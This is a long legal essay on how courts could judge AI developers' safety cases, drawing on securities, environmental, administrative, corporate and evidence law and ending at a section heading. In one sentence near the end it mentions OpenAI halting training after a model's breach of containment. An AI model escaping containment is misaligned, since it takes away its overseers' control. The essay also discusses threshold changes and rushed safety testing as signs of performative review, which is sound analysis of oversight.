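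The reasoning that applies to "we believe our contracts are lawful" extends easily to "we believe our model is safe to release." An investor would have a plausible claim if a developer put the second sentence in a registration statement when nobody had tested the model for the danger in question, or when its own testers had reported that they could not rule the danger out. The claim would concern the gap between the inquiry the words implied and the inquiry that took place, so the investor would not have to prove that the model was unsafe. A performative safety case differs from a substantive one in nearly the same way.

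Anthropic has filed a registration statement, and the nonprofits' complaint quotes an amended version from November 10, which warns that a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for the entire insurance industry to underwrite. Such warnings protect a company against investors who say they weren't told about the danger. They offer less protection when the company has made a specific assurance about testing, because an investor can know that a technology is risky and still believe the company's account of how it was tested.

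Investors who rely on a blog post or an interview rather than a registration statement usually have to sue under the general antifraud rule and prove intent or recklessness. Either way, securities law compensates people who overpaid for shares. A misleading safety case could endanger thousands of lives without moving the share price, leaving investors no loss to sue over. *Omnicare* may be more useful as a model for reading other laws, such as SB 53, which also forbids "misleading" statements. A state lawyer could argue that an assurance about catastrophic risk implies a serious inquiry, just as an assurance about legal compliance does.

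### Reviewing a regulator's decision

A court reviewing a public authority's judgment of a safety case would be in a position close to that of a court in a NEPA case. No US agency currently licenses frontier models, so the clearest prospect of such a review is in Europe. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, restrict their market access, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, an August 2026 article in The Next Web. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption puts internal testing outside the Commission's authority.

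A company that the Commission fined or restricted could challenge the decision in the EU courts, whose approach to forecasts resembles the hard look. In *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), the Commission had blocked a merger between two packaging companies because of what it predicted the merged firm would do. The Court of Justice ruled against the Commission. It accepted that the Commission has some latitude in economic assessments, but said judges must check that the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, includes all the information needed to assess a complex situation, and can support the conclusions drawn from it.

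A court that applied *Tetra Laval* to the AI Act would examine the Commission's reasoning, with the developer's safety case as part of the evidence. A developer with a weak safety case could win if the Commission argued badly against it, and one with a good safety case could lose if it never gave that case to the Commission. The test also mostly protects companies. When a regulator reads a performative safety case and does nothing, there may be no decision for anyone to challenge.

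### The First Amendment objection

A developer might answer a claim under SB 53 by arguing that the state cannot make it write about risk. The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to suppress it. The strongest precedent for developers is *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), from the federal appeals court that covers California.

NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, had challenged a California law on children's online safety. The law required companies to write a report on each service that children were likely to use, assess the risk that it would expose them to harmful content, and make a plan to reduce that risk before launch. The court held that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it forced companies to give opinions on a contested subject and in effect recruited them to censor material for the state. It applied strict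 scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, and decided that the state had less restrictive ways to protect children.

SB 53 also makes companies assess risks and publish the results, and a statement about the chance of catastrophe is hardly an uncontroversial fact. But the *NetChoice* judges said that a duty to measure certain risks of a service and report them to the government might be acceptable. They objected to making companies report on the risk that children would see disfavoured speech. Most of what SB 53 covers, such as a model breaking into a hospital's network, has little to do with anyone's speech. The weapons category is more open to challenge because a model helps with a weapon by producing information, although the statute excludes information that is publicly accessible from other sources in a substantially similar form.

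A pending case may show how far the objection extends to AI. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued to block a different California law, AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Sokhansanj notes that companies could raise the complaint's arguments against later transparency laws. American Bazaar reported that the trial judge refused to suspend the law because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. The case then went to the appeals court, and an opinion is expected later in 2026, according to *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page by CAIDP, which supports the law. A list of data sources is more factual than a risk assessment, so the objection could still succeed against SB 53 even if the state wins this case.

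Even if developers completely won a First Amendment challenge to mandatory publication of safety cases, most of the other routes to court would stay open. The challenge is to compelled speech, and companies choose whether to tell customers that their test environments are secure or investors that their models are safe. The First Amendment gives little protection to misleading commercial statements, so a developer could still have to defend in court a safety case it published voluntarily.

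## How far a court should defer to the developer

When an agency defends an environmental study in court, the judge must uphold the study if it was reasonable, even if the analysis seems thin or the forecast optimistic. A developer defending a safety case would want the same deference, and could argue that the people who built the model know it better than anyone else in the courtroom. But expertise is only one of the reasons courts defer to agencies, and most of the others apply poorly to a private company.

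### Two nuclear cases

Two of the Supreme Court's leading decisions on deference came from one long dispute over the waste from nuclear power plants. One was *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1978), which concerned the Atomic Energy Commission's general rule on how to count the environmental effects of nuclear fuel when licensing a plant. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the part about waste because it thought the Commission's procedures inadequate, although the Commission had followed every procedure the law required and added some of its own. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. Justice William Rehnquist wrote that agencies may grant the public extra procedural rights, but that courts are generally "not free to impose them". Congress had made the agency responsible for the decision, and the agency knew the industry better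 than a court did.

Under that system, a private utility that wanted to build a reactor had to file a preliminary safety analysis report, an early relative of the safety case. The Commission's staff and a committee of nuclear experts each reviewed the application and wrote their own evaluations, and then a three-member board held a public hearing. After these reviews and the hearing, the Supreme Court deferred to the Commission, not to the utility.

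The waste rule returned to the Supreme Court in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over licensing, told its licensing boards to assume that waste in a sealed underground repository would release nothing into the environment. It admitted that this "zero release" assumption was uncertain, because water might enter after an earthquake, a meteor strike or human digging. The D.C. Circuit objected that the rule kept this uncertainty from influencing any licensing decision. The Supreme Court upheld the rule, 8-0. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that the Commission was making predictions "within its area of special expertise, at the frontiers of science", and that a court reviewing such predictions must generally be "at its most deferential".

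Lawyers often quote that sentence without the two reasons that come before it. The first is that the assumption had a limited purpose, since the Commission was not using it to choose a disposal method or a site. The second is that it was a single figure in a table that the Commission had deliberately made pessimistic elsewhere, for instance by assuming that all the radioactive gases in the fuel would escape before the repository was sealed. O'Connor also relied on the Commission's disclosure of the main uncertainties, and on staff studies that modelled what contaminated water would do.

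Few safety cases would meet all those conditions. Suppose a developer assumes that its model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, and so leaves out the safeguards against such help. The whole case then depends on one uncertain assumption, with no caution elsewhere to offset an error. *Baltimore Gas* gives that developer much less support than its most famous sentence suggests.

### *Seven County* and its first year

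The current law comes from *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, decided on May 29, 2025. A group of Utah counties wanted to build an 88-mile railway connecting the oil-rich Uinta Basin to the national network. The Surface Transportation Board, which approves new railways, held six public meetings, received more than 1,900 comments and published an environmental impact statement (EIS) of over 3,600 pages, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out that the report itself took up only about 600 of those pages, and the rest was supporting material and replies to comments.

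The Board studied the railway's effects on wetlands, land use, air quality and wildlife. It acknowledged that the line would probably increase drilling in Utah and refining on the Gulf Coast, and estimated that the resulting emissions could reach 0.8% of the national total. But it did not fully analyse those effects. Environmental groups sued, as did Eagle County in Colorado, which expected more oil trains. In 2023 the D.C. Circuit held that the extra drilling and refining were foreseeable effects that the Board should have studied, and it cancelled the approval.

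The Supreme Court reversed, 8-0, with Justice Neil Gorsuch not participating. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for five justices, said that the central principle of review in NEPA cases "can be stated in a word: Deference." In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the court had told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of statutes. Kavanaugh reconciled the two rulings by explaining that a judge decides what the word "detailed" means in NEPA, but that how much detail a particular study needs is mostly a matter of fact and of discretion that Congress gave the agency. Courts owe those choices "substantial deference" and should not "micromanage" them if they fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness". The majority also held that the Board did not have to study separate drilling and refining projects, which is relevant to how broad any assessment must be.

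Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, reached the same result on narrower grounds. By law the Board could not reject a railway because of what its trains would carry, so no finding about drilling or refining could have changed its decision. Sotomayor reasoned that NEPA does not require an agency to gather information it cannot act on. This reasoning would rarely help an AI developer. A company is free to delay or cancel a release over any risk it finds, so it could hardly call a serious risk irrelevant to its decision.

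Commentators disagree about how much *Seven County* changed. The Harvard Law Review comment criticizes the majority for taking only a few sentences to classify the issue as one of discretion rather than law, which leaves the justices free to pick the level of deference one statute at a time. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) reads the decision more narrowly. It notes that the majority called the question "not close", so the case did not test the limits of deference. It predicts that agencies will keep losing when they miss something major or appear to act in bad faith.

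WilmerHale's *One Year After Seven County* (2026), a review by a law firm that advises companies on environmental permits, found that agencies had won more than 80% of the 44 trial and appeals court decisions it examined. Judges deferred on methods, alternatives, scope and level of detail. In some cases the agency had never explained why it left something out, and the court itself decided where the agency's review could stop, then deferred to that limit.

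Agencies were already winning most NEPA cases before *Seven County*, so not all of this is due to that ruling. *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)*, by Danko, Hernandez and Wagner, reports that agencies won outright in 71% of the federal appeals decided in 2025, and in 92% of those decided after the Supreme Court ruled. The later group contains only about a dozen cases, so a couple of different results would have changed the 92% figure considerably.

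The agencies that lost had made mistakes that a judge could see without second-guessing any science. Bloomberg Law's *Forest Service Must Redraw Maps for Washington Logging Project* (2025) describes a case in which the Forest Service approved timber work on 40,300 acres of the Colville National Forest under a plan that postponed decisions about particular sites. The judge found the agency's maps too vague to show where the logging would happen. WilmerHale adds that courts faulted other agencies for ignoring obviously adjacent projects or for not analyzing combined effects at all.

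In *Miller v. U.S. Forest Service* (2025), a property owner without a lawyer challenged plans to expand visitor facilities near Alaska's Mendenhall Glacier. The Forest Service had assumed that visits would grow by 2% a year and built that growth into all six of its development options. The court held that the agency had defined the project's purpose too narrowly and considered too constrained a range of alternatives, but rejected her other claims under the National Environmental Policy Act, as the U.S. Forest Service (2025) acknowledged in a later brief. So even a very deferential court can detect when a document's conclusion was assumed from the start, which is one of the most common ways for a safety case to be performative.

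### Whether the reasons hold for a company

Judges and scholars give several grounds for deferring to agencies. Congress delegated the decision to the agency, the agency has expertise, it answers to the public, it hears comments before deciding, and it has a mandate to pursue the public interest.

Delegation is the most important ground for deference in law, because Kavanaugh relied on it to reconcile *Seven County* with *Loper Bright*. No legislature has asked OpenAI or Anthropic to decide how much risk the public should bear. A developer covered by California's SB 53 can make a narrower claim to deference, since the statute lets each company choose the thresholds and safeguards in its own framework. A judge who prefers stricter thresholds probably has no authority under SB 53 to impose them. But the statute does not let the company decide whether it followed its framework or whether its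 public statements about risk were misleading.

A frontier developer may have a stronger claim to deference based on expertise than any agency. Its staff built the model, ran the tests and can see results that nobody outside the company has seen. But this knowledge also makes it easier for the developer to mislead others, or to mislead itself without anyone noticing. BAE Systems had plenty of engineering expertise when it helped to write the Nimrod safety case. O'Connor's point about the frontiers of science is also weaker for a company with money at stake, because the company's hopes can most easily influence a prediction when nobody else can check it.

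A judge can find that a developer failed to support its risk estimate without producing a replacement. That is all the D.C. Circuit or the Supreme Court would do to an agency. A developer could object that a judge who rejects its forecast has to make another, and is even less qualified to do so. That objection is fair only against judges producing their own risk estimates.

Voters have some remedy when an agency uses its discretion badly, because they can replace the president or the members of Congress who oversee it. The link to the president is now stronger because the Supreme Court has overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that let Congress protect the heads of independent commissions from being fired at will (Hickman, Pierce and Walker, *Summer 2026 Update*, 2026). A developer, by contrast, answers to its board and investors. Anthropic also has its Long-Term Benefit Trust,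 but the public cannot choose or remove the trustees.

Open comment also improves the record a judge sees. When 1,900 people and organisations write to the Surface Transportation Board, some will know about an error, and the Board's replies show how it handled the criticism. A developer usually publishes its safety documents at release, when outsiders can no longer influence the decision. OpenAI's internal dissenting report only partly makes up for this, because its author sees only what the company has.

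Even agencies' neutrality is doubtful. Glicksman (2025), in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, argues that Congress passed NEPA because it worried that development-minded agencies could be captured by the interests they were supposed to regulate. The Atomic Energy Commission, which won in *Vermont Yankee*, was responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power. Partly for that reason, Congress had abolished it by the time the case was decided. The Forest Service often reviews its own logging projects.

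A developer could argue that having an interest is not enough to rule out deference, because courts defer to agencies that want their own projects to go ahead. That argument has some force, but courts defer to those agencies because Congress chose them despite their leanings, and nobody chose the developer. The developer's staff may also own shares whose value depends on the next release, whereas a forest supervisor earns the same salary whether or not anyone cuts the trees.

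### Full deference, none, or deference after a check

Those who favour full deference to a developer's technical judgment worry that judges and juries will be swayed by hindsight, since any forecast that a disaster was unlikely looks careless after it happens. Litigation can also make documents worse. In *Supreme Court limits scope of environmental review*, Howe reports Kavanaugh's complaint that intrusive review had led "litigation-averse agencies" to spend more time and write even longer studies. A developer that expected a judge to scrutinise every sentence might well produce a 3,600-page safety case that nobody at the company used.

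At the other extreme, a court could give the developer no deference, because it is an interested party defending its own work. This is close to ordinary law, where a judge hearing a negligence or consumer-deception claim does not defer to a car maker about its brakes or to a drug company about its pills. The company presents its evidence, the other side challenges it, and the judge or jury decides. The developer already has some protection, because the plaintiff normally carries the burden of proof and loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. If the court also deferred to the developer, a plaintiff could show that the safety case was probably wrong, and perhaps careless, and still lose.

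A third view would make deference depend on whether an independent body had checked the safety case. The nuclear cases support this view best, since there the utility's report reached the court only after experts and officials had examined it. This approach would also give developers a reason to let outsiders examine their safety cases. Illinois's audits could provide some of that checking.

Outside review can also be performative. Haddon-Cave's Nimrod Review found that QinetiQ, the independent adviser on the aircraft's safety case, had approved BAE's work without properly checking it. A judge would need to know who picked and paid the reviewer, what the reviewer saw, whether it could publish an unfavourable conclusion, and whether the company changed anything as a result. A review should add very little weight to a safety case if the reviewer spent three days with a finished model and signed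 a confidentiality agreement.

Even a good independent review should not settle the question for a court. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a musician lost an arm after a clinic injected a nausea drug in a risky way. The Food and Drug Administration had approved the drug's warning label, yet the Supreme Court let stand a jury verdict that the warning was inadequate. If approval by a federal regulator does not automatically protect a company, a report from an auditor the company hired should not either. Under the most defensible version of the third view, a court would give a technical judgment more weight if it had been independently reviewed, in proportion to how searching the review was.

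### The business judgment rule

A developer's lawyers would probably mention the business judgment rule, corporate law's doctrine of deference. Courts presume that a company's directors made a decision on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that it served the company. A shareholder who sues over a bad decision has to overcome that presumption. The Delaware courts set out this version of the rule in *Aronson v. Lewis* (1984), and both Anthropic and OpenAI have Delaware companies at the top of their businesses.

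The presumption fails if the directors did not inform themselves. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the board of Trans Union approved the company's sale after a two-hour meeting, with no written analysis of the price. The Delaware Supreme Court held the directors liable without deciding that the price was too low. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), after a listeria outbreak at the ice cream maker Blue Bell killed three people, the same court let a shareholder's suit proceed because the complaint plausibly alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. These decisions closely resemble hard-look review, since the judges examined what the directors knew and asked, and left the business choice alone.

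But the rule is a poor fit for claims by the public. Shareholders choose to invest, elect the directors and share in the profits when a gamble succeeds, so it makes sense to limit their complaints when one fails. Someone injured in a cyberattack by an escaped model did none of those things.

The rule also defines conflicts of interest narrowly. Directors lose its protection if they stand to gain personally at the company's expense, but the rule exists to protect plans to make money for the company. Delaware's statute on public benefit corporations, companies that must weigh a public purpose against profit, goes further. Shareholders cannot successfully challenge a director's decision about that balance if it is informed, disinterested and not so bad that no person of sound judgment would approve it. Owning shares does not by itself make a director interested. A board could therefore release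 a model to make money and be fully protected against its own shareholders, but that protection would not be evidence that the company had been careful with everyone else.

### How courts screen experts

The treatment of expert witnesses is a closer model, because the law there assumes that a qualified expert may be working for one side. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a morning-sickness drug had caused birth defects, the Supreme Court held that before a jury hears a scientific expert, the judge must check that the testimony rests on reliable methods. It suggested considering whether the theory can be tested and has been, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the method gives wrong answers, what standards control its use, and whether the field accepts it. The Court later extended the check to engineers and other technical experts.

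Those questions suit a safety case well. If a test is meant to show whether a model can help an attacker break into a power grid, a judge can ask whether the test has ever detected a model that had the ability, how often it misses one, and whether people outside the company have tried it. A developer that could not give an error rate would not necessarily lose, because many new methods lack one, but it would have to explain why anyone should trust the result.

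*General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) deals with the step from evidence to conclusion. Robert Joiner, an electrician with lung cancer, blamed chemicals in the equipment he had worked on. His experts relied partly on studies in which researchers had injected huge doses into infant mice, which developed a different kind of cancer. The Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the testimony. The Court held that a judge need not accept an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's say-so, and may find "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the opinion.

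The AI template that Feakins and colleagues criticised has the same gap, because it contains evidence but no argument. A court could use *Joiner* to ask how a developer got from "the model failed these 40 tasks" to "the model cannot do serious harm", without working out the true level of risk. The suits against OpenAI are pending in California's state courts, which do not follow *Daubert* itself. But the state's Supreme Court drew on *Joiner* in *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012) when it told judges to exclude expert opinions that rest on speculation.

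Expert screening is a limited model because it only determines what evidence a jury may hear, and a safety case that passes could still be wrong or careless. The party that offers an expert also has to show that the testimony is reliable. If the state puts OpenAI's safety case before a jury as proof of what the company knew, OpenAI is not asking the court to accept its science, and there may be nothing to screen. The screening tests are most useful when a developer relies on its own safety case and asks the court to believe the conclusion.

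### What carries over

No court has yet decided how much weight a frontier safety case deserves. These precedents best support deferring more on some questions than on others, as in *Seven County*, where judges decide what the statute means and leave most technical choices to the agency.

| Question for the court | Weight for the developer's answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which tests and threat models to use | Considerable, if the developer explained its choice | Experts can reasonably differ, and a judge has no better method to offer |
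| What the results imply about real-world risk | Some, and more after a searching independent review | The developer knows most but also has the most to gain |
| Whether staff ran the tests and the safeguards worked | None | These are ordinary facts, and the company holds the records |
| What a statute or a published promise means | Little or none | Interpretation is the court's job |
| How much danger the public should accept | None | No legislature gave the company that decision |

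The reasoning in *Vermont Yankee* applies only in part. Under SB 53, a judge should hold a developer to the procedures in its own framework and not invent new ones, because the legislature left the company to design them. But in a negligence case, a judge or jury can expect precautions that no statute or framework mentions.

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows how the distinctions might work. A judge would decide independently whether the framework's extra safeguards depended on a model's ability to work alone for long periods. Whether this model had that ability is a technical question, and OpenAI's choice of test would deserve some respect. But if OpenAI tested the model on hour-long tasks and drew a conclusion about week-long ones, it would have to explain how the results supported that conclusion.

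## Whether the analysis came before the decision

A judge doesn't need expertise in AI to find out when a company decided to release a model. If the company committed to the release before the safety case was finished, the safety case could not have changed the decision, however good its science. Timing is therefore a sensible first check. It is harder to tell a commitment from a plan, because companies schedule launches months ahead and most schedules can still change.

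### Reasons given at the time

A court reviewing a federal agency normally looks only at the record, the documents officials had before them when they decided. The leading case, *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), concerned a plan to build Interstate 40 through a park in Memphis, Tennessee. Congress had allowed the Secretary of Transportation to approve such a road only if there was no "feasible and prudent" alternative. The Secretary approved the route without recording why. When opponents sued, the government produced affidavits written for the lawsuit, and the lower courts relied on them. The Supreme Court dismissed the affidavits as "post hoc" (after the event) rationalizations and ordered a review of everything that had been before the Secretary when he decided.

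The justices also addressed when judges may question officials about their thinking, which judges usually avoid. If the officials made findings when they decided, a challenger must first make a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior". If they made no findings, the judge may call them to testify, because there may be no other way to review the decision.

The rule against defending a decision with reasons supplied later is older. In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), the Commission had approved a utility company's reorganization on condition that its managers give up shares they had bought while the plan was pending. It wrongly said that court precedent required this condition, then defended the order on a new ground, its long experience with reorganizations. Justice Felix Frankfurter refused to consider whether that would have been a good reason,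 because Congress had given the policy judgment to the Commission and a court could not supply a judgment the Commission had not made. The Commission later reached the same result with new reasons, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1947.

The *Chenery* rule applies only to agencies. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* (Stack 2007) points out that courts regularly uphold statutes for reasons Congress never gave, and that appeals courts affirm judgments that trial judges explained badly. A developer sued for negligence could likewise have an expert hired after the accident testify that the release had been reasonably safe. Later analysis would help much less where the claim depends on what the company had checked before it spoke, as it does under *Omnicare* and arguably under SB 53's good-faith exception. Tests run after an assurance cannot show that the company had a reasonable basis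 for giving it.

### Contrived reasons

An agency can also give reasons on time that are not its real ones. In 2018 Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross added a citizenship question to the 2020 census, saying that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The government first handed over an incomplete record and later agreed to add more than 12,000 pages of internal material.

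Those pages showed that Ross had started work on the question about a week after taking office, with no sign that he was interested in voting rights. The department's policy director did not know why Ross wanted the question but saw it as part of the job to "find the best rationale". The director approached two other government offices before Commerce went to the Justice Department's civil rights division. Commerce staff then helped write the Justice Department's letter requesting the data.

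In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), five Supreme Court justices concluded that the voting-rights explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census "seems to have been contrived" and sent the decision back. The same opinion held that the evidence before Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross supported the decision, so an explanation can fail because it played no real part in a decision, even if the evidence would justify that decision. Chief Justice John Roberts kept the ruling narrow by accepting that officials may start with firm preferences and have unstated motives alongside the stated one. Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the court had never struck down an agency action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason, and warned that opponents can allege pretext in almost any decision.

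A plaintiff would prove little by showing that a developer released a model to make money, because that motive is undisputed. The closer parallel would be a message from an executive, sent before the tests meant to settle the question, asking staff to find an argument that the model falls below a danger threshold.

### Commitments made before the study

Environmental lawyers call it predetermination when an agency commits to a result before finishing its study. The leading example is *Metcalf v. Daley* (2000), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Makah, a tribe in Washington State with a treaty right to hunt whales, wanted to resume hunting after about seventy years. They needed a quota from the International Whaling Commission, and in March 1996 the federal ocean agency, NOAA, signed an agreement to request one for them.

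NOAA had not begun an environmental assessment. It announced one in July 1997, after a lawyer for opponents of the hunt complained, and circulated a draft 28 days later. On October 13 it signed a second agreement with the tribe. On October 17, the day before the whaling commission met, it issued the final assessment with a finding of no significant impact.

The court held that NOAA had made an "irreversible and irretrievable commitment of resources" in 1996. The most damaging evidence was the first agreement, which NOAA could have made conditional on the environmental findings but did not. The assessment also warned that withdrawing support would probably cause a serious dispute with the tribe. The judges ordered a new assessment and said that if the matter returned to court, the government would have to show it had been objective. The government wrote another assessment but again prepared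 no full impact statement. In *Anderson v. Evans* (2002), the Ninth Circuit found that substantial questions remained about the hunt's effects.

Judge Andrew Kleinfeld dissented in *Metcalf* because the majority had identified nothing wrong with the assessment's contents. He also thought the agreement was not final, since the government still had to issue regulations before anyone could hunt.

In *Davis v. Mineta* (2002), the Tenth Circuit had stronger evidence that the decision came before the analysis. The city of Sandy, near Salt Lake City, had hired an engineering firm, Horrocks, to draft the Federal Highway Administration's environmental assessment of a five-lane road through a park. Horrocks's contract required it to circulate the assessment by October 25, 1999, and to have a finding of no significant impact signed by February 25, 2000, so the firm had promised the result before doing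 the study. Highway officials also asked for the finished finding to be removed from the document before the public saw it, which suggested that the comment period was a formality. A law firm working for the defendants warned that the assessment dismissed alternatives in a conclusory way. The officials agreed with many of the criticisms but did not fix the problems.

The deadline alone would not have been enough to show that the decision came before the analysis. NEPA itself now sets deadlines for studies, and a developer may reasonably give its testers one. Horrocks's contract was a problem because it required a passing result by a set date.

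Eight years later, the same court made such claims much harder to win in *Forest Guardians v. United States Fish and Wildlife Service* (10th Cir. 2010). The case concerned a plan to release captive-bred falcons in New Mexico. An environmental group said that the Service had promised the outcome to the Peregrine Fund, which bred the birds. Its evidence included emails in which a Service biologist called the plan "a done deal".

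The court held that predetermination occurs only when an agency, before finishing its study, irreversibly commits itself to a plan that depends on the study reaching a certain result. The biologist had no power to commit the Service. The Service's grant agreement with the Fund did not help the challengers either, because it provided for more work if the plan went ahead and for research and breeding if it did not. The court contrasted this with an earlier case in which an assistant secretary announced a snowmobile ban in Yellowstone at a press conference before the study was complete.

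If a court applied the *Forest Guardians* test strictly, hardly any developer would fail it, because a company can almost always postpone a launch, at some cost, until it releases the model. But the test comes from NEPA, and a judge deciding whether a safety assurance was honest and reasonable would not have to follow it. A launch date that a chief executive announced before safety testing would be relevant evidence even if the company could have changed it. A contract that let the developer delay delivery if the model failed a safety test would suggest that the developer had not already decided to launch.

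### Who wrote the analysis

A developer writes its own safety case, which seems a greater conflict of interest than NEPA's rules allowed. The 1978 national regulations required agencies to choose the consultants who drafted impact statements, and required the consultants to declare that they had no financial or other interest in the outcome. But courts often forgave a conflict if the responsible agency had supervised the work. The White House council withdrew those requirements in 2025, along with the rest of its NEPA regulations.

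In *Associations Working for Aurora's Residential Environment v. Colorado Department of Transportation*, the Tenth Circuit (1998) considered a contractor, CH2M Hill, that had worked on a Denver-area interchange since 1985 and might have hoped for more work if the project went ahead. The court found no enforceable promise of future work. It added that the state department had in any case supervised the study closely enough to protect its integrity.

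Congress took a similar approach in 1975, when it amended NEPA to let state agencies draft some impact statements. A federal official must still independently evaluate the draft and remains responsible for its "scope, objectivity, and content", according to the statutory text reprinted by the Transportation Research Board (2019). In a Vermont highway case the next year, an appeals court noted that the federal official had spoken to the state's main author two or three times a week and had visited the route, according to the opinion on Justia.

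The 2023 amendment that lets private sponsors draft their own studies also requires the agency to evaluate each one independently and take responsibility for it. *Project sponsor opt-in fees for environmental reviews*, added to the U.S. Code in 2025, lets a sponsor pay a fee towards the review and requires the sponsor to declare whether it intends to write the document itself.

An environmental study can be valid even if its author has a stake in the outcome, provided that someone else evaluated it and had the power to reject it. *Davis* shows that the evaluation must also make a real difference to the study. Highway officials in that case had rejected Horrocks's first draft, but the court was unimpressed because the main faults remained.

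No US official has to evaluate or adopt a frontier safety case, so a judge would have to look for independence inside the company or in an outside review. How the safety case's writers are paid also matters. A safety team bonus that depended on launching by a certain date would closely resemble Horrocks's contract.

### What to look for in a developer's files

A single document is unlikely to prove that a company decided before doing the analysis. A court would more often have to combine several weaker signs, most of which can have an innocent explanation.

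| Evidence | Sign that the decision came first | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Dated drafts | The first draft says the model is safe, and the conclusion never changes as results arrive | The authors began with the claim they meant to test |
| Launch dates and contracts | The company promised a date with no exception for a failed test | It was willing to break the promise and pay |
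| Danger thresholds | Staff raised a threshold after the model crossed it | They had already documented that the old one measured the wrong thing |
| Outside evaluators | They had a few days, or saw only an early version | The company tested the later changes itself |
| Staff objections | Nobody replied until after the release | A manager dealt with them in a meeting |
| Earlier releases | No finding ever delayed or changed one | Staff fixed problems earlier, during training |

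OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 shows how these signs can combine. In July, The Washington Post reported that staff felt pressed to fit a new set of safety tests into about a week to meet a date their leaders had chosen, and that the company had invited employees to a launch party before testing began. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but accepted that the launch had been stressful. These facts would not meet the *Forest Guardians* test, because the company could have cancelled the party, but they would give a judge good reason to ask what would have happened if the model had failed on the last day of testing.

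Courts would need to take particular care when a developer has changed a threshold. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI said it had only clarified an ambiguous rule. Internal messages from before the model's results came in could support or undermine that account. If staff had always read the rule the way OpenAI now does, the timing of the published clarification would matter much less.

The last row of the table comes closest to the definition of a performative safety case, because it tests whether evidence has ever made a difference. As an invented example, suppose a careful review would find a reason to delay one release in ten. A developer that reviewed carefully would then have about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of completing 20 reviews without a delay. Such a record would suggest that the reviews were performative, but it would be far from proof. A developer could respond with counterexamples,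 as OpenAI could with its training halt in September 2026, although OpenAI was responding to an actual breach of containment and not to a finding in a safety case.

### Getting the documents

An agency being sued has to compile its record and give it to the court. A company has no such duty, so a plaintiff has to obtain the material through discovery, in which each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses under oath. A state attorney general can also issue subpoenas before suing, but these can yield little. The complaint in the California Attorney General's *People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation* alleges that OpenAI responded to subpoenas with little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

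Discovery can still reveal more than an agency's record would. In *Metcalf* the government produced 172 documents and blacked out parts of 17 under a privilege that protects officials' internal deliberations. Private companies have no equivalent privilege. A plaintiff can request a developer's drafts, emails and chat messages, and can question the people who wrote them without first showing bad faith. OpenAI reviews a model at each stage, which should also leave dated documents that a plaintiff could request.

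Investors can lose, however, because they can't get the evidence in time. Federal securities law generally halts discovery while a judge considers a motion to dismiss, so an investor relying on *Omnicare* has to describe what was missing from the company's inquiry before getting access to the files that would show it. The investor may need a whistleblower to do that.

Developers will object that their files contain trade secrets. In California the owner of a trade secret can refuse to disclose it unless the refusal would conceal fraud or otherwise cause injustice. In *Bridgestone/Firestone v. Superior Court* (1992), a case about an allegedly defective tire, a state appeals court held that a plaintiff who wants a secret formula must show specifically why they cannot prove their case without it. A plaintiff could probably meet that standard more easily for test results and release memos than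 for a model's training methods.

Judges can also issue protective orders that limit sensitive documents to lawyers and approved experts, and in software disputes they often require experts to inspect source code on a computer with no internet connection. These restrictions would suit safety evidence that could be dangerous if leaked, such as working cyberattacks or laboratory questions about pathogens. SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must generally explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

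Legal privilege is harder to overcome, because it protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers however relevant they are. In *Costco v. Superior Court* (2009), the California Supreme Court held that a judge could not privately read a lawyer's opinion letter to decide which parts were privileged, though California judges may privately inspect material that a company claims is a trade secret. Privilege could therefore tempt a developer to have its lawyers commission every frank risk assessment, in the hope of keeping those assessments out of court.

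Attorney-client privilege covers what people told their lawyers, not the underlying facts, so test logs remain available even if someone attached them to a legal memo. A report that the company needed for its ordinary business does not become privileged just because a lawyer received a copy. A developer that relies on a privileged assessment in its defense will usually have to disclose it.

A judge may not understand the documents presented in court, but California and federal judges can both appoint their own experts. In the 1990s, a federal judge appointed a neutral panel of scientists to assess whether silicone breast implants caused disease. An expert appointed to assess a safety case can rerun the tests as well as read the case, if the company has kept the model and the test scripts. Rerunning the tests would show whether executives had reported the real result, though not what they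 would have done with a worse one.

### Whether discovery teaches staff to write less

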